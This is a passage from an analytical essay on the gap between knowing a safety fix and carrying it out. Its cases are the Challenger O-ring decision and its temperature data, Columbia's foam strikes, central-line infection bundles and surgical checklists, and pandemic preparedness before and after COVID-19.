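Mulloy argued that NASA had flown 24 times without any limit on joint temperature and that the night before a launch was a poor time to invent one. He also had results from two tests at 30°F in which a ring had sealed, though in a test device rather than a real joint. George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch over Thiokol's objection.

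Thiokol asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about 30. Thompson sketched the joint again for the managers, and Boisjoly showed them his photographs of the blackened grease. Both stopped when they saw they weren't persuading anyone. Jerald Mason, the senior executive present, said it was time for a management decision and asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The four managers then agreed to recommend launching. They reasoned that the primary ring could withstand much more erosion than it had shown so far, and that the secondary would seal if the primary failed. When the call resumed, Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke up.

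Lund later explained that Thiokol normally had to prove to Marshall that it was ready to fly, but that night his team was trying to prove that the motor would fail, and could not. NASA had reversed its usual rule and put the burden of proof on the people warning of danger, as Robert Kehoe had routinely done for leaded gasoline.

Three officials did not hear about Thiokol's objection before the launch: Aldrich; Jesse Moore, the headquarters official in charge of shuttle flights; and Gene Thomas, the launch director. Thomas testified that he would not have launched below 53°F if he had known. At about 11:30 p.m. Mulloy and Reinartz telephoned Aldrich to say that rough seas might keep ships from recovering the boosters, but they did not mention the O-rings. At 5 a.m. they told Marshall's director, William Lucas, that Thiokol had raised a concern about the cold and that everyone had resolved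 it.

The air was 36°F when Challenger took off, 15 degrees colder than at any earlier launch, according to the commission's findings in the Los Angeles Times (1986). The commission estimated that parts of the joints were as cold as 28°F, give or take five degrees.

### The temperature data

In discussing temperature, the managers compared only the flights with damage. Seven earlier flights had damaged field joints, at 53, 57, 58, 63, 70, 70 and 75°F. Those temperatures are spread fairly evenly, so cold seems to have little to do with the damage. But a list of damaged flights cannot show how often cold flights suffered damage, because it leaves out all the flights that came back clean. Adding them, using the commission's figures, gives a different picture:

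| Joint temperature | Flights | Flights with field-joint damage |
|---|---|---|
| 53 to 63°F | 4 | 4 |
| 66 to 70°F | 10 | 2 |
| 72 to 81°F | 9 | 1 |

The table excludes one flight whose boosters sank. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven with damage would be 35 in 8,855, or about 1 in 250. That somewhat overstates the evidence, because the dividing line between the four coldest flights and the rest was chosen after looking at the data.

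The higher leak-test pressure probably contributed to the damage, but it doesn't account for the effect of temperature. People could have confused the two effects because all four cold flights came after technicians raised the test pressure on the field joints to 200 pounds per square inch, which left extra holes in the putty. Among the 15 flights tested at that pressure, all four cold ones had damage, but only two of the 11 warmer ones did.

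The statisticians Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley analysed the record in *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle* (1989). They used logistic regression, which estimates how the odds of an event change as something else changes. Their equation for damage to the primary ring in a field joint was:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = 5.085 − 0.1156t

Here p is the probability of damage to each of the six primary rings and t is the joint temperature in degrees Fahrenheit. At 60°F the equation gives a probability of 14%, or an average of just under one damaged ring per flight. At 31°F, the temperature they used for Challenger, it gives 82%, or an average of about five of the six.

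Most damaged rings still sealed, so the researchers also had to estimate how often gas would get past the primary ring and then the secondary. They put the chance of a catastrophic joint failure at 13% or more at 31°F and around 2% at 60°F. If the six joints were equally likely to fail, and failed independently, a 13% chance that at least one would fail means about 2.3% per joint.

These estimates are shaky. The coldest earlier flight was 22 degrees warmer than Challenger's 31°F, and no secondary ring in a field joint had ever failed, so the last step relied on very little evidence. Still, even a rough version of this analysis would have favoured waiting. The 2% estimate for 60°F also suggests that waiting for mild weather would not have been enough. Most flights were warmer than that, but a 1-in-50 chance of losing the crew is a large risk to take to launch on schedule.

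### Why they kept flying

The Rogers Commission devoted a chapter of its report to pressures on the shuttle system. NASA flew nine missions in 1985 and hoped to reach 24 a year by 1990. The commission also concluded that Thiokol's managers had changed their recommendation to please a major customer. Mulloy's remark about April is consistent with schedule pressure. But NASA had called off the launch earlier that day because of crosswinds, and Hardy said he would accept a refusal from Thiokol. Managers were willing to delay for a danger they recognised, so schedule pressure does not explain why they failed to recognise this one.

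In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan coined the term normalization of deviance to explain why the flights continued. It describes how people gradually come to accept a known anomaly because it has not yet caused a disaster. At first, nobody expected the O-rings to erode. When they did, engineers studied the erosion, decided how much was tolerable and recommended flying. Each safe return then became evidence that the risk was acceptable, and the next, slightly worse result looked like a small step. In her account, the managers mostly followed NASA's rules and believed they were being careful. People have since applied the term beyond spaceflight, including to AI companies.

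The record supports much of Vaughan's theory. In 1985 Mulloy treated erosion as acceptable if it fell within earlier experience, and a commissioner, the physicist Richard Feynman, compared the practice to Russian roulette. Boisjoly, too, testified that he had been comfortable flying under normal conditions because tests suggested the secondary ring would work in the first moments after ignition. But Ray had objected to the joint since 1977, and Ebeling had told colleagues that Thiokol should stop shipping motors. The theory therefore describes the official position better than what everyone believed, and it needs to explain why the dissenters' views did not reach senior managers. The commission thought Marshall tended to keep its problems to itself.

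Edward Tufte, an expert on the display of data, put more of the blame on the charts. In *Visual Explanations* (1997), he argued that the engineers had the right theory but presented it badly, and that a single graph of damage against temperature for every flight would have made the danger obvious. Wade Robison, Boisjoly and two colleagues replied in *Representation and Misrepresentation* (2002) that the engineers did not have all the temperatures Tufte plotted. His graph also put O-ring temperatures and air temperatures on the same axis, and it showed overall damage, while the engineers were most worried about gas getting past the primary ring.

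The reply is a convincing defence of people who had an afternoon to prepare, but less so of Thiokol and NASA, which had a year after the cold launch to gather the temperatures and never did the analysis. NASA's culture may have discouraged it. IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* (1989) blames the agency's resistance to calculating the probability of accidents, and quotes NASA's former head of reliability as saying, "Statistics don't count for anything."

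### The new joint and the loss of Columbia

Shuttles flew again on 29 September 1988. The new field joint had a metal lip that kept the tang and clevis from spreading apart, a third O-ring, and heaters to keep the rubber warm. Overlapping insulation replaced the putty. No booster joint failed catastrophically in the 110 flights that followed. The adoption lag was 11 years, counting from Ray's recommendation in 1977, but the work took less than three years once the accident had stopped NASA from flying with the old joint in the meantime.

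Boisjoly complained in *NASA, Morton Thiokol Must Rethink Risk* that neither organisation had adequately changed its approach to risk. In January 2003 a piece of insulating foam fell from Columbia's fuel tank during launch and hit the left wing. Hot gas entered the wing through the damage when the shuttle returned on 1 February, and all seven astronauts died.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board reported in August 2003 that NASA had repeated much of the pattern from Challenger. Under the design rules, the external tank was not supposed to shed debris, but foam had come off on more than 80% of the flights with usable pictures, and managers treated it as a maintenance problem. After a large piece struck a booster in October 2002, they allowed the next shuttle to fly before dealing with the cause. While Columbia was in orbit, engineers asked for pictures of the wing, but managers did not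 pursue them, and the engineers again had to prove that the situation was unsafe.

The board concluded that NASA had not fixed the organisational failures behind the Challenger accident. Vaughan worked for the board and helped write its comparison of the two accidents, so its conclusion isn't independent support for her theory. But the record of foam strikes doesn't depend on her, and it shows that NASA had fixed the joint much more thoroughly than it had fixed its way of judging risk.

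## Central-line bundles and surgical checklists, 2001 to 2026

By the 2000s, hospitals knew how to prevent many infections, but their staff often skipped some precautions. The difference between adopting a fix on paper and carrying it out reliably is the execution gap. It affected both fixes in this section: five steps for inserting a central venous catheter and a checklist for surgical teams. The evidence for the five steps is fairly strong. Hospitals around the world adopted the surgical checklist within a few years, but researchers still disagree about how many deaths it prevents.

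### The five steps

A central venous catheter, or central line, is a thin tube that runs into a large vein and ends near the heart. Doctors use it to give drugs and fluids, but it can let bacteria into the blood. In *An Intervention to Decrease Catheter-Related Bloodstream Infections in the ICU*, Pronovost, Needham and colleagues (2006) reported that about 80,000 of these infections occur in American intensive care units each year, causing up to 28,000 deaths.

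Doctors can prevent many of these infections with five steps, which hospitals call a bundle. They wash their hands. They put on a cap, mask, sterile gown and gloves, and cover the patient with a large sterile drape. They clean the patient's skin with chlorhexidine, an antiseptic. They avoid the femoral vein, in the groin, if they can. Finally, they take the line out as soon as the patient no longer needs it.

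The CDC had recommended all five steps by 2002, so that is a reasonable fix date. None of them needs expensive equipment or extra staff. Yet when a project to spread them across Michigan began in October 2003, only 13 of the 67 participating hospitals had chlorhexidine in their central-line kits. In April 2004 the organisers wrote to the hospitals' chief executives asking them to stock it. Six weeks later 56 hospitals had it in stock, and 43 had put it on their central-line supply carts.

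### What happened in Michigan

Peter Pronovost, an intensive care doctor at Johns Hopkins University, put the five steps on a checklist for his own hospital in 2001. The Michigan project extended the idea to 108 intensive care units, of which 103 reported data. They had 85% of the state's intensive care beds.

Pronovost and colleagues counted infections per 1,000 catheter-days, meaning days that a patient had a central line in place. The average rate fell from 7.7 before the project to 1.4 after 16 to 18 months. After adjusting for hospital size and type, they estimated a 66% drop.

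The median infection rate fell from 2.7 to zero, which people often describe as infections falling to zero. A median of zero means that at least half the units had no infections in a given three months. That is less impressive than it sounds, because the typical unit had recorded only two infections in the whole baseline period.

Of the study's 103 units, 48 supplied no baseline data, mostly because they had started using the steps immediately. The missing baselines probably did not create the result, since the 53 units with complete data improved even more. The lack of a comparison group outside the project is a more serious problem, because infections might have been falling anyway. The researchers also did not measure how often doctors followed the steps, because they lacked the resources to observe insertions.

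Later studies did have comparison groups. One compared 95 hospitals in the project with 364 others in the region and found a larger fall in in-hospital deaths at the project hospitals, but not in deaths within 30 days. Another randomly assigned hospitals elsewhere to the programme, and their infections fell faster than the general trend. So the benefit is probably real, but some of the 66% reduction may have come from improvements that were already under way.

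### Why doctors followed the steps

*Explaining Michigan* (Dixon-Woods, Bosk and colleagues, 2011) says that the project worked by changing how staff treated one another, and it rejects as a myth the popular account that gives most of the credit to a simple checklist. Two of the five authors, including Pronovost, had run the project and knew it well, but the team developed its explanation afterwards and did not test it.

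One change was that each unit received its infection rate alongside the anonymous rates of the others. Intensive care doctors had tended to regard these infections as a normal part of the job, which was harder to believe once they saw that similar units had far fewer. Many units also displayed the number of weeks since their last infection, which let staff see the otherwise invisible benefit of prevention.

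Peer pressure also helped. Forty units signed up at first, and others asked to join as word spread. Up to 500 people attended the project's residential workshops, and teams used regular conference calls to discuss how to handle colleagues who refused to cooperate. If a unit did not send in its data, the organisers contacted the hospital's chief executive. They asked the unit to leave if the data still did not arrive, but no hospital withdrew.

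The most radical change gave nurses the authority to stop doctors. A nurse watched each central-line insertion and was supposed to halt it if the doctor skipped a step, except in an emergency. Some doctors worried about looking stupid, and some telephoned the organisers to complain that the project was stirring up a revolution among the nurses. Nurses did not want to get their "heads bitten off", so the organisers told them to call if a doctor would not stop. No nurse ever did, but nurses reported that threatening to call worked very well.

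The engineers who opposed the Challenger launch had no comparable route past their managers. In Michigan a nurse could go over the doctor's head.

Johns Hopkins had treated the Michigan study as exempt from full ethics review and had waived patients' consent. In late 2007 the federal Office for Human Research Protections, acting on a complaint, decided that this was a mistake because the project was research on human subjects, and data collection in Michigan stopped. The surgeon Atul Gawande criticised the decision in the *New York Times*. In February 2008 the office said the hospitals could continue because they were now using the steps as ordinary care and no longer studying them.

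The interruption was short, but the requirement behind it was odd. A hospital needed permission to tell its doctors to follow the same five steps only if it also set out to study whether they worked.

### Matching Michigan

England tried to repeat Michigan's success with a programme called Matching Michigan, which ran from April 2009 to March 2011 in more than 200 intensive care units. The final rate in adult units was 1.48 infections per 1,000 catheter-days, almost the same as Michigan's 1.4.

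The units had joined in four groups at different times, so researchers could compare those already in the programme with those still waiting. Infections were falling just as fast in the waiting units. The first group started with an average rate of 3.7, and each later group started at about the level the previous one had reached after joining. Infections that patients caught outside intensive care, which the programme did not target, also fell at the same rate. If the study had used Michigan's simpler design, the programme would have appeared to cut infections by more than half.

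For *Explaining Matching Michigan* (2013), Dixon-Woods, Leslie and colleagues spent about 910 hours observing 19 units, 17 of which were in the programme. The programme transformed one of the 17, boosted five, and made little difference to the other 11. Staff in only eight units understood that they should go through the checklist during the insertion instead of using it to audit the procedure afterwards, and only two units consistently used it that way.

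However, the observers found that staff in all 19 units knew the steps and mostly followed them. Handwashing was consistently good, and doctors routinely used chlorhexidine. The government had been pressing hospitals about infections for years. From 2001 it made them report bloodstream infections with MRSA, a bacterium resistant to many antibiotics. It gave inspectors new powers in 2006 and had made the central-line steps official policy by 2007. Staff often found this pressure harsh, and some saw Matching Michigan as more of the same. In one unit somebody crossed out the name on the programme's file and wrote "Exceeding Michigan".

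Most English units had reached low infection rates in a different way, with more government pressure and less enthusiasm. They hadn't used the checklist as intended, which suggests that what mattered was whether doctors performed the steps. Some doctors didn't perform them all. One junior doctor said that a consultant made trainees insert lines with gloves as their only protective clothing, because he did it that way himself.

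### Payment rules and recent infection rates

Governments have also used money to encourage prevention. In October 2008 Medicare, the American public insurance programme mainly for older people, stopped paying hospitals extra to treat central-line infections caught in their care. In England, some hospital trusts joined schemes in 2009 that made part of their income depend on showing that they followed good practice. Both policies reward prevention, but hospitals could also benefit from recording fewer infections under the American policy or from keeping better paperwork under the English schemes.

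Reported infection rates depend heavily on how infection is defined. *Surveillance of catheter-associated bloodstream infections* analysed intensive care records from 2016 to 2021, covering 28,267 catheter-days. A broad definition, which counts bloodstream infections in patients with a central line when there is no other apparent source, gave 109 cases, or 3.86 per 1,000 catheter-days. A strict definition, which requires evidence that the line was the source, gave five, or 0.18 per 1,000. Michigan used a broad definition, so comparing its rate with a hospital's rate under a strict definition would be misleading.

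Spain began a similar programme in 192 intensive care units in 2009, and the risk of infection halved in 18 months. But *Trends in the epidemiology of catheter-related bloodstream infections*, which follows hospitals in one Spanish region from 2007 to 2019, found that infections from some other types of catheter, including those that enter through a vein in the arm, rose on ordinary wards while rates in intensive care fell. The increase may partly reflect changes in which patients get such catheters, but it could also have happened because hospitals concentrated on the units where programmes were counting infections.

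Some hospitals still have infection rates well above Michigan's starting point. Children at one Indonesian hospital had an average of 12.7 infections per 1,000 line-days from June to August 2022, according to *Implementation of central venous access device care bundles using a plan-do-study-act approach*. The rate fell to 8.6 in the three months after staff introduced bundles. With 20 infections before and 12 after, the difference could easily be due to chance.

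### The surgical checklist

The World Health Organization (WHO) launched its surgical safety checklist in June 2008. Gawande led its development. The surgical team goes through the checklist's 19 items aloud during three pauses.

| Pause | When | What the team checks |
|---|---|---|
| Sign in | Before anaesthesia | The patient's identity, operation and consent; the mark on the surgical site; the anaesthetic machine and drugs; the pulse oximeter, which measures oxygen in the blood; allergies; breathing risks; likely blood loss |
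| Time out | Before the first cut | Everyone's name and role; the patient, site and operation; antibiotics within the past hour; the concerns of the surgeon, anaesthetist and nurses; any scans the surgeon needs |
| Sign out | Before the patient leaves the room | The name of the operation performed; counts of instruments, sponges and needles; labels on specimens; equipment problems; concerns about recovery |

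Alex Haynes, Gawande and their colleagues tested the checklist in eight hospitals in eight countries and published the results in January 2009. They compared 3,733 patients who had surgery before the hospitals introduced the checklist with 3,955 who had it afterwards. The share with a major complication fell from 11.0% to 7.0%, and the share who died in hospital fell from 1.5% to 0.8%. The near-halving of mortality rests on fairly small numbers, roughly 56 deaths before and 32 after, and the study had no control group.

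Health services adopted the checklist quickly. *Implementation of World Health Organization behaviorally anchored rating scale and checklist utilization* reports that England and Wales ordered their hospitals to use it in the same month the study appeared. The hospitals had until February 2010 to comply, according to *WHO Surgical Checklist and Its Practical Application in Plastic Surgery*. By these dates, formal adoption took less than two years, though actual use may have taken longer.

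### Ontario's results

From July 2010, the Canadian province of Ontario required hospitals to publish how often they used a surgical checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared more than 200,000 operations at 101 hospitals, performed in the three months before and the three months after each hospital introduced a checklist. Adjusted for differences between patients, the death rate was 0.71% before and 0.65% after. The complication rate barely changed, from 3.86% to 3.82%.

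The drop in deaths was small enough to be due to chance. The odds ratio, which compares the odds of dying after the change with the odds before it, was 0.91 (95% confidence interval 0.80 to 1.03), so the data are consistent with anything from a 20% reduction in the odds of death to a 3% increase. This rules out an effect in Ontario as large as the one in the eight hospitals, but a modest benefit is still possible and would save many lives across millions of operations.

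Haynes and Gawande objected that most of the Ontario operations were outpatient procedures, such as eye surgery, in which hardly anyone dies. That is a reasonable criticism of the overall figure, but Urbach and colleagues also looked separately at patients who stayed in hospital. Those patients' death rate fell by about 8%, from 1.71% to 1.58%, which was similar to the fall among all patients. Haynes and Gawande also thought the analysis came too soon after the checklist was introduced. Analyses using longer and shorter periods gave similar results, though they can't rule out benefits that take years to appear.

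### Inflated results or unused checklists

Urbach and another surgeon, Justin Dimick, debated Haynes and Gawande in *Is WHO’s surgical safety checklist being hyped?* (2019). Urbach and Dimick thought the early results were too good to be true. Hospitals were already supposed to be doing most of the things on the list, and nobody had shown that any one of them reduced deaths. Surgery was already getting safer, so improvements found in a before-and-after study could have had other causes. People may also work more carefully when they know researchers are studying them. Urbach and Dimick still wanted hospitals to keep using checklists, because the lists help teams work together.

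The only published randomised trial at the time took place in two hospitals, where different departments began using the checklist at different times. Complications fell, but any fall in deaths was not statistically significant. Urbach and Dimick noted that the researchers had left out patients whose teams were supposed to use the checklist and didn't. This could have made the checklist look more effective than it was if teams tended to skip it in difficult cases.

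Haynes and Gawande argued that the checklist works if hospitals introduce it properly. They pointed to South Carolina, where hospitals could volunteer for coaching and team training. Deaths after inpatient surgery fell by 22% in the hospitals that completed the programme and did not fall in the others. In Scotland, where a national safety programme carefully supported hospitals, deaths after inpatient surgery fell by 39%. There was no such fall among patients who did not have operations, so a general improvement in hospital care is a less likely explanation.

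Neither case shows the effect of the checklist alone. The hospitals that finished South Carolina's programme may already have been the best at improving, and deaths did not fall across the state as a whole. Scotland's programme included other safety measures too. Haynes and Gawande accepted much of this criticism, but replied that even motivated teams need tools. They were defending a checklist they had helped create, and Gawande earns royalties from writing about it.

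Both sides are probably partly right. The first study most likely exaggerated the benefit, since better-controlled studies found less. But the Ontario study tested an order to use the checklist and report its use. Nobody independently watched how teams carried it out, so the study can't show what would happen if every team used the checklist well.

The surgical checklist is therefore a less certain example of a tractable problem than the five steps. Neglecting it would be a scandal if it halved deaths, but most of the benefit may come from months of training and coaching, which would cost much more than a printed checklist.

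### Compliance on paper and in practice

Ontario's hospitals reported using the checklist in 92% of operations from April to June 2010, and never less than 98% after that. By 2013 nearly all the large community hospitals reported 99% or 100%. Doubt was a common reaction, as in The Hospitalist's headline *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely*. The government published each hospital's figure, and the person who supplied it was often a nurse in the same operating theatre, so it was obviously tempting to record the checklist as done even when it wasn't. Haynes and Gawande say that England had a similar problem, because the government ordered hospitals to use the checklist without helping them to do it. Hospitals documented it in nearly every operation, but teams often did not perform it meaningfully.

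After one Dutch hospital made the checklist compulsory, staff completed it fully in only 39% of operations. Urbach and colleagues cite figures showing that patients with a complete checklist were much less likely to die than patients before its introduction, while those with no checklist were more likely to. The lack of a checklist can't explain the higher risk, because the earlier patients didn't have one either. Teams probably skipped it when patients were very ill or needed surgery urgently, which would also make the completed checklists look more effective than they were.

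Direct observation is more reliable. Researchers have developed a scale for observers to rate how well a team performs each part of the WHO checklist, which would distinguish a real conversation from a nurse reading to an inattentive room. This takes far more work than counting forms, and most of the large studies have not done it. In the pooled international studies that Haynes and Gawande cited in 2019, teams used the checklist in 75% of operations, but that figure is little evidence of how well they used it.

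Researchers have studied hand hygiene much more thoroughly. In a 2019 review of research in intensive care units, Kathryn Lambe and colleagues found that staff cleaned their hands about 60% of the times they should have. The average was about 65% in high-income countries and 9% in low-income ones. These figures may be too high, because people tend to clean their hands more often when they know someone is watching.

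## Pandemic preparedness before COVID-19, and since

A government may wait decades to find out whether its pandemic preparations work, whereas hospitals can count their infections every month. After SARS in 2003, the influenza pandemic of 2009 and the Ebola epidemic that ended in 2016, experts asked for much the same things: stocks of protective equipment, laboratories that could quickly test far more people than usual, surveillance to catch new diseases early, and rehearsed plans. Many of these were still missing in Britain and the United States when COVID-19 arrived.

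### What experts asked for

SARS emerged in southern China in late 2002. It was caused by a coronavirus, one of a family of viruses that doctors had mostly associated with colds. It infected about 8,100 people and killed 774. Britain had 368 suspected cases but only one confirmed infection, according to *The resilience and preparedness of the United Kingdom* (Hallett, 2024). That was the first report of Britain's public inquiry into COVID-19, which is chaired by Heather Hallett, a former judge.

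Philip Mortimer, a virologist from Britain's Public Health Laboratory Service, warned in 2003 that SARS could return and that the country might not be able to control another outbreak. He wanted a coordinated network of public health laboratories, local testing capacity, contact tracers and isolation beds, and cautioned against relying on mathematical models of epidemics instead. That June, a British exercise called Shipshape drew attention to contact tracing, quarantine and border health measures.

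In 2005 the WHO's members agreed to revise the International Health Regulations, which require every country to be able to detect and respond to dangerous outbreaks. Ten years later, 67% of them fell short by their own assessment.

After the 2009 pandemic, Britain paid for "hibernated" studies, which scientists design in advance so that they can start as soon as a new disease appears. Hallett reports that the government committed about £3.8 million to nine contracts for these studies between 2009 and January 2020. The government's main funder of health research spends more than £1 billion a year.

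The most detailed estimate of what preparedness would cost came after the Ebola epidemic that killed more than 11,000 people in West Africa. *The Neglected Dimension of Global Security* (National Academy of Medicine, 2016), the report of an international commission, called for about $4.5 billion a year in extra spending, or 65 cents for each person in the world. According to the National Academies' *Future Pandemics Pose Massive Risks to Human Lives, Global Economic Security* (2016), up to $3.4 billion of this would go to public health systems in low- and middle-income countries and $1 billion to research on medical products. The rest would strengthen the WHO and pay for emergency funds.

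The commission put the expected loss from pandemics at more than $60 billion a year. The figure comes from *Modeling the Economic Threat of Pandemics* (El Turabi and Saynisch, 2016), which modelled how many pandemics the 21st century might bring and what they would cost the world economy. The average includes rare, enormous disasters, so in most years the actual loss would be far smaller and spending on preparedness would look wasted.

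At these figures, the programme would pay for itself if it prevented 7.5% of the loss. The commission acknowledged that the modelling was very uncertain. Its estimate is more likely too low than too high, because it counted only economic damage. Economists who also put a value on the lives lost later estimated the annual loss from influenza alone at about $500 billion.

About three-quarters of the money was for poorer countries. Rich countries were supposed to pay for their own preparations, so the plan would not have funded respirators for American hospitals or contact tracers in Britain.

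### What governments knew by 2019

In October 2016 the British government held Exercise Cygnus, a three-day rehearsal for a severe influenza pandemic. Its final report judged the country's preparedness "not currently sufficient" for the extreme demands of such a pandemic, Peters reported in *The MJ*, a local government magazine. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry heard that central government had kept the lessons secret from local councils, which would have to carry out part of any response. Earlier in 2016, in Exercise Alice, officials had rehearsed an outbreak of Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS), which, like COVID-19, is caused by a coronavirus.

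The Department of Health and Human Services ran Crimson Contagion, the American equivalent of Cygnus, from January to August 2019. Federal agencies and 12 states responded to an imaginary influenza virus from China that made 110 million Americans ill and killed 586,000. A draft report that October described confusion over who was in charge and said the country could not make enough protective equipment for itself.

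The shortage of equipment was foreseeable. During the 2009 pandemic, the American government distributed about 85 million N95 respirators, close-fitting masks that filter out at least 95% of very small particles, from its emergency stockpile, and it never replaced most of them. Budgets were tight, and the stockpile's managers gave priority to drugs and vaccines that had few other buyers, such as those against anthrax and smallpox. By early 2020, the stockpile had about 12 million respirators left.

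Replacing the 85 million N95 respirators would have cost only about $85 million. But officials thought a severe pandemic might require 3.5 billion, so even a fully restored stockpile would have met less than 3% of the need. It could have protected hospital staff for the first weeks while factories increased production.

In September 2019 the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, a panel convened by the WHO and the World Bank, published *A World at Risk*. It warned that a fast-moving respiratory disease could kill 50 to 80 million people and destroy nearly 5% of the world economy. The board also complained of a cycle of panic and neglect, in which governments spend heavily during an outbreak and lose interest once it ends. The 2016 commission had made the same complaint.

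### Planning for influenza

Britain had a pandemic strategy from 2011, but it was written for influenza. Hallett concludes that the country "prepared for the wrong pandemic". She accepts that putting influenza first was understandable, because it was and still is the biggest predictable pandemic risk. It had caused the pandemics of 1918, 1957, 1968 and 2009, while SARS and MERS together had killed fewer than 2,000 people. She faults planners for effectively leaving out everything else. In 2017 and 2018 the WHO listed SARS and MERS among the diseases that most urgently needed research, and in 2018 it added "Disease X", a placeholder for a pathogen not yet identified.

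Planning for the wrong disease affected what the British government was ready to try. Its 2011 strategy concentrated on treating patients and reducing the impact of a new influenza virus, because planners assumed that nobody could stop one from spreading. Health workers had stopped SARS by finding and isolating the people who had it. COVID-19 was harder to contain because many infected people had no symptoms, and tracing might have failed in Britain even with good preparation. But the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Statement by the Chair on the Module 1 Report* (2024) points out that the country had no system of testing, tracing and isolation that it could expand quickly, and that the government abandoned the 2011 strategy, which nobody had ever properly tested.

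Hallett writes that better planning might have avoided some of the human harm and financial cost.

### The 2019 rankings

In 2019 many people in Britain and abroad believed the UK was among the countries best prepared for a pandemic. The first Global Health Security Index, published that October by the Nuclear Threat Initiative and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, seemed to confirm this. Researchers scored 195 countries on how well they could prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks. The United States came first with 83.5 out of 100, and the UK second with 77.9. New Zealand was 35th and Vietnam 50th.

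By the end of 2020, New Zealand had recorded 25 deaths from COVID-19 and Vietnam 35. The UK had recorded more than 70,000 and the United States about 350,000.

One reason for the mismatch is that the researchers mostly scored what a country had, such as laboratories, laws and published plans. They had no good way to measure whether its leaders would use them promptly. This is another execution gap, like the one between a hospital's checklist policy and what its surgical teams do. The researchers ranked the United States 175th for access to healthcare, but its strengths elsewhere outweighed this and other weaknesses in the total score.

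Raw death counts make the Global Health Security Index look like a worse predictor of COVID-19 deaths than it was. Rich countries have more old people, who are much more likely to die of COVID-19, and they record deaths more completely. Ledesma and colleagues (2023), who included some of the index's creators, adjusted for age and under-reporting and found that countries with higher scores tended to have lower excess mortality. The United States still did far worse than its score would suggest.

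### What voters reward

Hallett suggests that politicians are tempted to deal with the problem in front of them instead of one that may never arrive. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, tested whether American voters encourage this. They matched federal spending on natural disasters in about 3,100 counties with the results of five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. Relief spending included payments to farmers for lost crops. Preparedness spending included flood defences and planning for earthquakes. In simplified form, their model was:

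Vote = β₁·Damage + β₂·Relief + β₃·Preparedness + β₄·Previous vote + county effect + year effect + error

Vote is the share of a county's vote won by the president's party. The county and year effects account for lasting differences between counties and for national conditions in each year, respectively. Damage and both kinds of spending enter the model as ln(dollars per person + 1), so that a few very large sums don't dominate the result.

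In the fuller version of the model, the coefficient for relief was 0.454, so raising relief in a county from $1 to $10 a person gained the president's party about 0.77 percentage points. The researchers estimated that each extra vote cost about $27,000 in relief. The coefficient for preparedness was −0.136 with a standard error of 0.104, so there was no sign that voters rewarded preparedness.

Yet Healy and Malhotra estimated that a dollar spent on preparedness prevented $7.37 of damage in a single four-year election cycle and about $15 over time, assuming 4% interest and defences that lose 6% of their value a year. Given the standard error, the long-run figure could be anywhere from roughly $3 to $27. It is also an average over past projects, and the next project might be less worthwhile. From 1985 to 2004 the government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief but only $195 million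 on preparedness.

Voters may fail to reward preparedness partly because its benefits are invisible, since nobody sees the flood that a levee prevented. But they also ignored visible relief spent on shared needs such as clearing debris, while rewarding relief paid directly to individuals, so part of the result may be that people like receiving money. Only 0.4% of preparedness spending went to individuals, too little to show whether voters would reward prevention that reached them personally.

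The study covers natural disasters in one country, and even there relief does not always win votes. After Hurricane Katrina in 2005, the government sent more than $94.8 billion to the Gulf Coast, but the president's party lost heavily in the next two elections. Healy and Malhotra suspect that voters remembered the bungled response in the first days. Gasper and Reeves (2011) studied elections for president and governor from 1970 to 2006 and found that voters punished incumbents for severe weather damage but responded much more strongly to what officials did about it.

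Voters will sometimes pay for prevention soon after a disaster. In 2006, 64% of Californian voters, including many who lived nowhere near the levees, approved $4.1 billion in borrowing for flood control. Their interest may not last. In late 2006, 30% of New Orleans residents put repairing the levees and other flood defences among their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% of the city's voters named flood protection as their top concern, though the two surveys asked slightly different questions.

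### Learning from a recent outbreak

Taiwan and South Korea kept up their preparations for longer. SARS killed dozens of people in Taiwan in 2003. The next year the government set up a permanent command centre for epidemics and required hospitals to keep stocks of protective equipment. By the end of 2020 Taiwan had recorded seven deaths from COVID-19, in a population of more than 23 million.

South Korea learned from its 2015 outbreak of MERS, which began in May when a man returned from the Middle East with the disease. It spread through hospitals, infected 186 people and killed 38. The government was slow to test people and at first refused to name the affected hospitals. Afterwards it changed the law so that laboratories could use new tests in an emergency before full approval. It also hired more disease investigators and gave them access to patients' phone locations and card payments.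 In December 2019 its disease control agency rehearsed a response to an unknown pneumonia brought back from China.

These measures cost little money, but patients lost some privacy under the tracing powers, and other countries might reasonably have refused to accept that. Besides experience, the two governments had geographic advantages, since Taiwan is an island and South Korea's only land border is closed.

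Canada's experience shows that a recent outbreak is not enough to keep a country prepared. SARS killed more than 40 people there, mostly around Toronto. Ontario then bought about 55 million respirators but let most of them expire without replacing them. Taiwan and South Korea had written their lessons into laws and permanent organisations, which are harder to neglect than a stockpile. Britain had much less experience to draw on, with one confirmed case of SARS and five of MERS. It went about 17 years without the testing and tracing that Mortimer had asked for in 2003.

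### What governments have built since

Britain opened a National Situation Centre in 2021 to bring together data during emergencies. Hallett recommended a national pandemic exercise at least every three years, with the findings published within three months, and an independent body to advise on preparedness. She gave the governments of the UK six months to respond. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *About this module* records that she published an update in January 2025 after receiving their replies. In autumn 2025 the British government held Exercise Pegasus, a national pandemic exercise, nine years after Cygnus.

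The World Bank has hosted a Pandemic Fund since 2022 to help poorer countries prepare. It opened with around $1.5 billion in pledges, to be spent over several years. The 2016 commission had wanted $3.4 billion a year for the same purpose.

The WHO's members adopted a Pandemic Agreement in May 2025, without the United States, which had announced that it was leaving the organisation. They put off the hardest part, an annex under which countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens and in return get fair access to the resulting vaccines, tests and drugs. No country can sign or ratify the agreement until the annex is finished, according to a WHO release reprinted in Africa Global Village's *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations*.

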